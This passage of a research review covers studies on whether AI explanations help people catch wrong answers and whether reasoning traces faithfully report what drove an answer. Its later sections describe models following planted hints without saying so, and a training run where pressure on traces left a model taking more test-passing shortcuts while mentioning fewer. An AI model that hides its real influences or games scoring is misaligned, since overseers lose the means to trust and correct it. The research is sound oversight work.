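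Reasons made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, which improved discrimination between the two by 6.4 points, but Kim and colleagues do not report this effect as significant. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved discrimination by a significant 16.2 points (p = .002).

People nevertheless rated the reasons more highly. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, reasons alone scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, while links alone scored 4.45 and 3.90. The ratings for links were more useful because they differed more between right and wrong answers.

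Links helped most when people opened them, which they did only about a quarter of the time. People accepted 63% of wrong answers after opening a link, 76% when they didn't open the links provided, and 80% when there were no links. Careful people may have clicked more, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Another 29 said they had rejected Theta's answers because it gave no sources. This could not have helped them identify wrong answers, because the researchers had assigned the links at random.

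The links were also better than many that assistants provide. They all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. An assistant that cites pages that don't exist or don't support the claim could make wrong answers more believable.

An earlier, smaller study by the same team let 16 people question ChatGPT freely. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked a source. One task was to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant noticed only after opening a source. Further prompting helped less. When participants repeated their tasks with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", they corrected a wrong answer in only three of 47 tasks, though most of their first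 answers had already been right.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

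This fits the verifiability argument, because a reader can catch such a contradiction without knowing anything about South America. It also shows how little people check, since seven in ten still accepted the answer. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so nobody knows whether contradictions would have made people reject right answers too.

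If contradictions do help readers, a reasoning summary that smooths them away has a cost.

### Arguments for and against

An assistant can also point out possible problems with its own answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25. The participants judged answers by DeepSeek's R1 to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could have solved the problems alone. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

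| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Explanations people found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

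In these figures, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every form of explanation than with the answer alone, and as good with traces as with two-sided arguments. This does not support the paper's abstract, where Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided justifications "persuasive but not informative" and describe two-sided arguments as the only form that genuinely improved this ability. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although they write that only two-sided arguments did both.

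The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

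People who read two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Traces raised acceptance to 64.5%, and one-sided justifications raised it to 66.0%. Two-sided arguments would be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

These results are uncertain because the groups were small, each judging about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from two-sided arguments would run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 34. No other form had a clearly larger effect. Some percentages also differ by about a point between the paper's tables. The good result for traces is especially uncertain because Fernandes and colleagues found in a much larger experiment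 that full traces lowered accuracy.

The last column of the table shows how often people said an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided justifications scored highest, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them to defend answers R1 had already given. The traces R1 wrote while working out its answers scored lowest.

However, a poor impression of a trace could help people judge answers. People who found a trace unhelpful judged 66.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.8% for those who found it helpful. They also accepted fewer answers (35.6% versus 86.7%). A confusing trace may have been a sign that R1 was having difficulty, and a polished justification written afterwards by another model would not contain that sign.

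Familiarity with the problem seemed to matter too. People who thought they might solve a problem given time judged correctly 64.0% of the time with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with two-sided arguments (61.5%). An objection to a right answer may have made them doubt what they knew, but these subgroups are even smaller than the full groups.

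### The layout of the steps

Layout can also affect how easy the same reasoning is to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. In one task, the researchers planted an error in some solutions, and participants had to find the faulty step or say there was none. Reporting an error in a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

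| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller problems but evaluate answers better with plain steps. The claim about evaluation has more support than the claim about preference. Thirteen people (26%) preferred plans, while 11 (22%) preferred plain steps and another 11 preferred smaller problems. People also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on them.

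The clearest mismatch was in the smaller-problems format, which participants most often chose as the best for evaluating reasoning critically but which had the highest rate of false alarms. However, each person looked for errors only once in each format, and about half of those solutions had no errors, so the percentages work out to about two false alarms with plain steps and five with smaller problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

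The gap in finding faulty steps is harder to dismiss. People found almost every error in plain steps but little more than half of those in plans. But the plain-step result rests on only six planted errors, and some errors may have been more obvious in one format than in another. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have spotted errors by comparing versions, whereas someone using an assistant normally sees only one.

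*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether interactive pages help people catch errors. Each of 125 undergraduates received ten solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three used a page that listed the key facts beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and let them move through the working at their own pace. Each of these three groups saw the working in a different format: text, lines resembling computer code, or a diagram.

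| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is a poor measure of whether students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group. The pages might have helped students see errors, or they might just have made them more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because suspicion alone does not show a student which step is wrong. The interactive groups did 13 to 19 points better on this measure. No two groups differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same test statistic for all three measures,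 which is probably a copying mistake.

Students performed better with the interactive pages and also preferred them. One reason may be that the pages made checking easier. A reader can check whether a step uses the right number by looking at the list of facts instead of searching the problem again, whereas a plan adds more text to check. But Zhou and colleagues changed the colours, the list of facts and the controls together, so it is unclear which helped. Their participants could also have solved the problems without AI. For a problem beyond the reader's ability, a better layout might make the steps easier to follow without making errors easier to see.

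### Stated confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly.

On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and the AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium confidence. People followed the high and low labels even though these labels were wrong almost as often as they were right.

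Misleading labels led people to give up their own right answers when the AI was confidently wrong, and to keep wrong answers when the AI was right but had low confidence. The second mistake was far more common, partly because people had few right answers to give up. In a pilot test, people working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

This experiment shows that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show that adding them helps, because every answer had a label. The matching and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence that expressing confidence can help. They found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence.

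In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The errors were recommending daily watering for a snake plant, multiplying a force by a mass instead of dividing, and giving the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 milligrams instead of 100. The screenshots had a confidence indicator, source icons, both or neither.

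On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. The researchers had assigned these labels without regard to whether the answer was right, so an arbitrary label changed ratings about as much as correctness did. Even if every right answer had been labeled high confidence and every wrong answer low confidence, the two effects together would have separated their ratings by only about 0.3 points.

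The differences between types of indicator were also small, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested whether source icons make an answer look better, not whether sources help people check it. It also measured what people thought of the answer but didn't measure whether they would have followed it.

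People interpret an AI's confidence differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages received the lowest trust ratings.

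Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable, because a confident wrong answer reduced trust more than a tentative one would have. But the puzzle experiment shows that caution could also lead people to reject right answers if the assistant expresses low confidence in too many of them.

### Evidence for each claim

When an answer ends with a list of links, the reader has to work out which page supports which sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does some of this work. It divides an answer into separate claims, matches them to evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and important points the answer leaves out.

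In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts about papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with ordinary citations. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations, a significant difference. The researchers edited the two texts by nearly the same amount, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations on a scale where 1 means leaving the text unchanged.

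PaperTrail seems to have left people with more doubts but too little time to act on them. They had about 20 minutes per text, the system was slow, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use, and one called it cluttered.

The study does not show whether PaperTrail helps people catch errors, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes corrected errors. Rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style would affect the score far more than replacing one false number.

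*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports an experiment in which similar information did change people's judgments. Participants saw two answers to the same question, one based on better sources, and chose which they trusted more. They chose the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 cases at first, and in 165 after seeing an explanation of where each answer came from or what it covered.

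However, the explanations nearly identified the weaker answer. One stated that the response "has no traceable origin", and another warned that it might miss important points. An assistant can give such a warning only if it can detect the weakness, which is hard. Even with this help, people did not prefer the better answer in 135 cases, and some said the other was clearer or more practical. Some also saw no need for sources for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments.

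### Choosing a form

For factual questions, the evidence is strongest for links. Kim and colleagues planned their analysis in advance, tested several hundred people and found that links had a clear effect on which answers people accepted, although the study used only twelve questions. The main problem is getting people to open the links. Kim and colleagues suggest placing them above the reasons, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant passage without leaving the chat. Neither team tested whether these changes would help people catch more errors.

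Whether to add written reasons to the links depends on how accurate the assistant is. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Kim and colleagues found, adding reasons would raise people's accuracy when the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time and lower it otherwise. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, adding reasons would raise people's accuracy from 69% to 74%, but they would catch 23% of the assistant's errors instead of 32%. A company might accept that tradeoff for trivia but not for medical advice.

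Confidence ratings are worth showing only if the developer has confirmed that they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones on the kinds of question users ask. This is easy to test before release because it requires only a set of questions with known answers, not human participants. The rating should also come with a plain statement of what it means.

User ratings are a poor way to choose between forms of explanation. Choosing by ratings would have meant picking reasons over links in Kim's experiment and one-sided justifications over every alternative in Palod's. In the puzzle experiment, people found advice more useful when the AI expressed high confidence, and whether that confidence was justified mattered much less.

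The evidence is too limited to rank traces, summaries and two-sided arguments. An experiment like Palod's would need about 85 people per group, not 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain in discrimination between right and wrong answers. Two-sided arguments are worth testing at that scale because they are easy to produce and could help people who cannot check an answer themselves. Interactive layouts should be tested with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Claim-by-claim evidence should be tested by planting known errors in a text, giving people enough time to use the tool, and counting how many of the errors they remove.

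## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer

An explanation can help someone catch an error even if the model made it up after answering. But a person who wants to know why an assistant gave an answer, for example whether it worked the answer out or just agreed with their guess, needs the stated reasons to be the real ones. The most common test is to introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether its reasoning trace mentions it.

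### The hint test

The usual version of this test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases where the model's answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, with the options 3, 7, 21 and 42, and answers 21. It is then asked again, with a remark at the start of the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 7, and it answers 7. In its trace, the model correctly notes that 7 divides both numbers. The case counts as unfaithful because the model's answer changed when the remark was added, but the trace doesn't mention the professor.

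If researchers ask 200 such questions and the answer changes to the hinted one on 50 of them, they score only those 50. If 20 of those 50 traces include a mention of the professor, the model's score is 20/50, or 40%.

The test is useful because the researchers know one thing that affected the answer, but even a perfect score would not show that the rest of the trace is accurate. Some answers also change by chance. If 2% of the model's answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, four of the 50 changes had nothing to do with the professor, so there was no influence to report in their traces. These chance changes matter little unless the hint changes few answers. Running each question several times without the hint would show how often they occur.

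Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples with the correct answers placed in a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned them.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) is the main test of models that had, and it used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

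### Results from 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 read each trace and judged whether the model had relied on the hint as a reason for its answer. It found that the model had done so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer.

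| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Trace gave the hint as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% |

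A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed only about 3% of answers, and chance could account for many of those changes. Young left the hint out of this comparison.

The overall figure of 69.7% is probably too high for everyday use, because it gives the most weight to the hints that changed the most answers. Many users mention what an expert thinks or what the assistant told them earlier, but few say they have broken into an answer key. For the two common hints combined, the hint appeared in the trace as a reason in 1,328 of 2,684 cases, just under half.

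Young suggests that models mention rule-breaking more readily because their training encourages them to flag it, and mention deferring to an authority less readily because it conflicts with their training to reason independently. The wording may also have contributed. The hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, so a model following it would naturally mention the information in its trace.

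The models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Young compared generations in two families. The newer model scored higher in both, with 89.9% against 74.8% for DeepSeek and 68.3% against 56.3% for Qwen, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish a trend.

Young's acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young gives several possible reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment. A single percentage therefore cannot measure how openly a model reports its influences in general.

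Models may also treat helpful and harmful hints differently. Cornish and Rogers (2025), whose experiment Young describes, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints, which pointed to a wrong answer, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model is more likely to mention a hint when it notices a conflict between the hint and its own working. Some of the helpful hints may also have had no effect, because the model would have solved the puzzle without them.

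When a user guesses correctly and the assistant agrees and gives good reasons, the user may take this as independent confirmation. If the guess influenced the answer, the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and the reasoning trace is unlikely to show that influence. Tests that use only wrong hints miss this problem.

### What reaches the final answer

Most users never see the raw trace, so Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The data came from the same 12 models, and the table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer.

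| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint words in the trace | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No hint words in the trace | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader would have found hint words in about a third of these cases from the answers alone, and in 88% from the answers and traces together. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that the trace had left out.

The gap between trace and answer varied by model and by type of hint. None of the 819 hinted answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained a hint word, although 93.0% of the traces did. Qwen3.5-27B had hint words in the trace but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of cases had hint words in both the trace and the answer, but when they followed a supposed earlier answer of their own, 72.2% had them only in the trace.

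The true gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The search words included "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand tokens could easily contain without referring to the hint. Keyword matching can therefore overcount, although Young considers it a cautious measure because it misses paraphrases. For the hint about an earlier answer, the search found keywords in at least 72.2% of traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 35.5% as giving the hint as a reason.

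Young describes the models as suppressing what their traces acknowledge. That may be right, but an answer to a multiple-choice question can also be short and leave out most of what came before it. A model that picks an option and adds two lines of chemistry may just be answering in the usual way. The reader is misled in either case, because those two lines look like the whole reason for the answer.

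### What counts as a mention

The results of the hint test depend heavily on who or what decides whether a trace has acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 traces:

- A search for set phrases, such as a reference to what the professor said, found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint.
- A combined method accepted every trace that matched a phrase and sent the others to a panel of three language models. It arrived at 82.6%.
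- Claude Sonnet 4, reading every trace, arrived at 69.7%.

The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. The combined method classified 97.3% of the traces with that hint as acknowledging it, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% that way. In 883 cases only the combined method found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. For example, a model might write in its trace that a professor favours 7, add that it is best to work the problem out independently, and then show that 7 divides both numbers. A phrase search would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a judge looking for the reason behind the answer might not, because the trace presents the arithmetic as the reason.

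The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across methods, which seems inconsistent with these changes.

Young compared the automatic methods only with one another, so it is not known which comes closest to human judgment. Zaman and Srivastava, who ran their own hint tests, checked their automatic judge against labels they made by hand. The judge matched these labels on 80% of traces, mainly because most traces did not mention the hint. It found only 31% of the traces that did, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint.

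The best standard for a user depends on where the hint came from. A user who typed in a guess already knows it is there and needs to know whether the model relied on it, so the stricter standard suits that case. If the hint was in a document the assistant retrieved, any mention of it would tell the user something new, so the looser standard is reasonable.

### Whether a trace can be faithful without naming the hint

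Zaman and Srivastava also object to the test. They reproduced the usual result on three small open-weight models, with at least 80% of traces failing. But the same traces often passed other faithfulness tests, which alter the trace or the model. This fits their view that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

One of their experiments asked whether a model that leaves out a hint would mention it on another attempt. They had each model answer each hinted question 128 times. If *n* of those attempts gave the hinted answer and *c* of the *n* traces mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* traces is

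1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, this chance reached about 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B when *k* was 16, and stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints hidden in the question's data or marked by black squares beside the answer, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the models could report the professor's influence but often left it out, whereas the failures with the other hints look more like real unfaithfulness.

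This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The formula gives a higher chance of at least one mention as *k* grows whenever only some traces mention the hint. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include a mention 89% of the time. If every trace had a 0.1% chance, the figure would be under 2%, and the curve would look flat. Zaman and Srivastava reply to a similar worry by arguing that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but the growth would differ when the starting rates are this far apart. Users also normally see only one trace.

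Another experiment gives their view better support. They took a trace that the model had written after seeing the hint but that did not mention it, and attached it to the question without the hint. If the hinted answer then became more likely, the trace itself must have carried some of the hint's influence. With *x* for the plain question, *x*ₕ for the hinted question, *c* for the trace written without the hint and *c*ₕ for the trace written with it, they compared two average changes in *p*, the probability of the hinted answer:

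direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect is the hint's influence when the trace stays the same, and the indirect effect is its influence through the trace. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, though it was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. When the hint gave away the answer in the question's data, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the traces did more to justify an answer the model already had.

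These results show that a trace which omits the hint can still help produce the answer, but not that a reader can learn from it why the model answered as it did. In the divisor example, the sentence about 7 dividing both numbers might well push the model towards 7. But the model may have written that sentence only because of the professor, and a reader would have no way of knowing that from the trace.

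The hint could affect the reasoning in several ways. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes between reasoning so illogical that the same model would reject it without the hint and a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. A reader might notice illogical reasoning, but a slight bias is much harder to see because each sentence can be reasonable even if the selection of sentences favours one answer. The hint might also act mainly on how the question is framed at the start of the trace, or on how the evidence is weighed near the end.

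A trace can also leave out evidence against the answer. Wang cites experiments in which a model's internal activity represented the facts correctly even though its output was biased. If this happens in the hint test, the trace gives reasons for 7 but omits both the professor and the model's own information that 7 is wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that doesn't require a hint. They work out which earlier steps each step of a trace logically requires, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on the earlier trace. This dependence, *D*, splits into *D*₂, which comes from the required steps, and *D*₁, which comes from everything else in the trace. The unfaithful share is *D*₁/*D*. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, the line 147 = 7 × 21 + 0 requires the remainders from the lines before it. If the model's choice of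 that line also depended on an abandoned attempt to factor the numbers, that dependence would count as unfaithful.

On mathematics and questions that need several facts, Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when the step to the answer was less faithful. Faithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so even a user who knew that a trace was faithful could not conclude much about the answer. The measure looks only at dependence between steps and takes the question as given, so it would not detect the effect of a hint in the question itself, which the hint test is able to detect.

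### How training changes what a trace discloses

If developers reward or punish what a model writes in its trace, the model can learn to write differently without behaving differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes such a case. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's trace. Google looked at shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

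During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often its traces discussed shortcuts would have seen an improvement, even though it was taking more shortcuts and leaving more of them unmentioned.

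The run was small and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning trace probably caused the fall.

Models can also learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them, even when training puts no pressure on their traces. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints much more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training neither rewarded nor punished them for mentioning the hints. In more ordinary training that rewarded right answers, the traces became somewhat more faithful at first and then stopped improving.

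Developers can also train models to disclose what influences their answers. Zaman and Srivastava describe a method that teaches models to state when they are exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They caution that the tests closely resembled the training examples, so the method may not work for other influences. A model could learn to report planted hints but not what affects its answers in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues trained models to score better on their measure of faithfulness without making the models' answers less accurate.

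A user cannot tell from a trace which of these kinds of training the model had. A trace with no sign of flattery or shortcuts could come from a model that avoids them or from one that has learned not to mention them. Only the developer can say whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

### What a user may infer from a trace or a summary

A user learns more from a trace that mentions an influence than from one that doesn't. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's guess, and in 20% of such cases the guess decided the answer. Suppose also that the trace includes the guess as a reason in half of the cases where it decided the answer, close to the rate for Young's two most realistic hints, and in 5% of the cases where it didn't. If the trace includes the guess as a reason, the chance that it decided the answer rises from 20% to 71%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to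 12%.

The absence of a mention is even weaker evidence in a summary. If the summary drops half of the relevant sentences at random, a mention is as strong evidence as before, but the absence of one lowers the chance only from 20% to 16%. A real summariser may not drop sentences at random. If it aims to explain the solution clearly, it would probably drop remarks about the user's opinion first, because they look like asides.

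A user who suspects that a guess in their question influenced the answer can run a rough version of the hint test by asking again in a new conversation, without the guess and with any memory of earlier chats turned off. If the assistant gives its original answer several times with the guess and a different one several times without it, the guess mattered, whatever the trace contains. This works for any influence the user can remove, such as a leading phrase or an attached document, but not for influences the user has not thought of or those from the model's training.

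Users can still check the arguments in a trace or a summary, and a false step is a reason to doubt the answer however the model reached it. But they cannot safely infer that the listed reasons determined the answer, or that the model had no information against it just because the text contains none.

The studies by Young and by Zaman and Srivastava tested open-weight models, not the summaries that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini display. The companies behind those assistants could run the hint test on their own products, because they can see the trace, the summary and the answer for every question. If they published how often each assistant's summaries mention a hint that changed the answer, users would know how much to trust a summary that doesn't mention one. The test should include hints that point to right answers, and people should check a sample of the automatic judgments.

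## Whether a model's explanations predict its behaviour, and whether training improves them

The hint test checks whether a model reports one influence that researchers planted. Simulatability is a broader standard based on how well explanations help someone predict the model's answers to other inputs of any kind.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor reads an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer to that input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also reads the model's answer, then predicts how the model would answer a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is more demanding, because in forward simulation the explanation can reveal the answer.

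### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the counterfactual version on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven public datasets. Most described a person in a few lines and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The test has four steps:

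1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, generally one that differs in only one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer. It predicts how the model under test will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
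4. The model under test answers the second case, and the researchers score the predictions.

Mayne and colleagues then calculate what they call normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. Suppose a predictor is right on 70 of 100 cases without explanations and 79 with them. Its errors fall from 30 to 21, so the gain is 9/30, or 30%. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%, because it removes three errors out of ten. A gain of 100% means the predictor makes no errors with the explanations, and a negative gain means the explanations cause more errors than they remove.

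The measure allows a fairer comparison between models that are easy or hard to predict, but it becomes unstable when the predictor is already very accurate. At a starting accuracy of 90%, one extra error in 100 cases changes the normalised gain by ten percentage points.

Explanations made the behaviour of all 18 models easier to predict, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when averaged over five predictors (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). This gain rose steadily with model size across six models in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Google's Gemma 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models.

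Some of the remaining errors would occur however good the explanations were, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the maximum was 91.0% and the actual gain was 34.9%.

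The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

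Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the person in the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Hidden social bias therefore does not seem to be the main cause, and the models seem to have had more trouble describing how they weighed complicated factors than disclosing embarrassing ones.

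### Why models can pass this test and still omit hints

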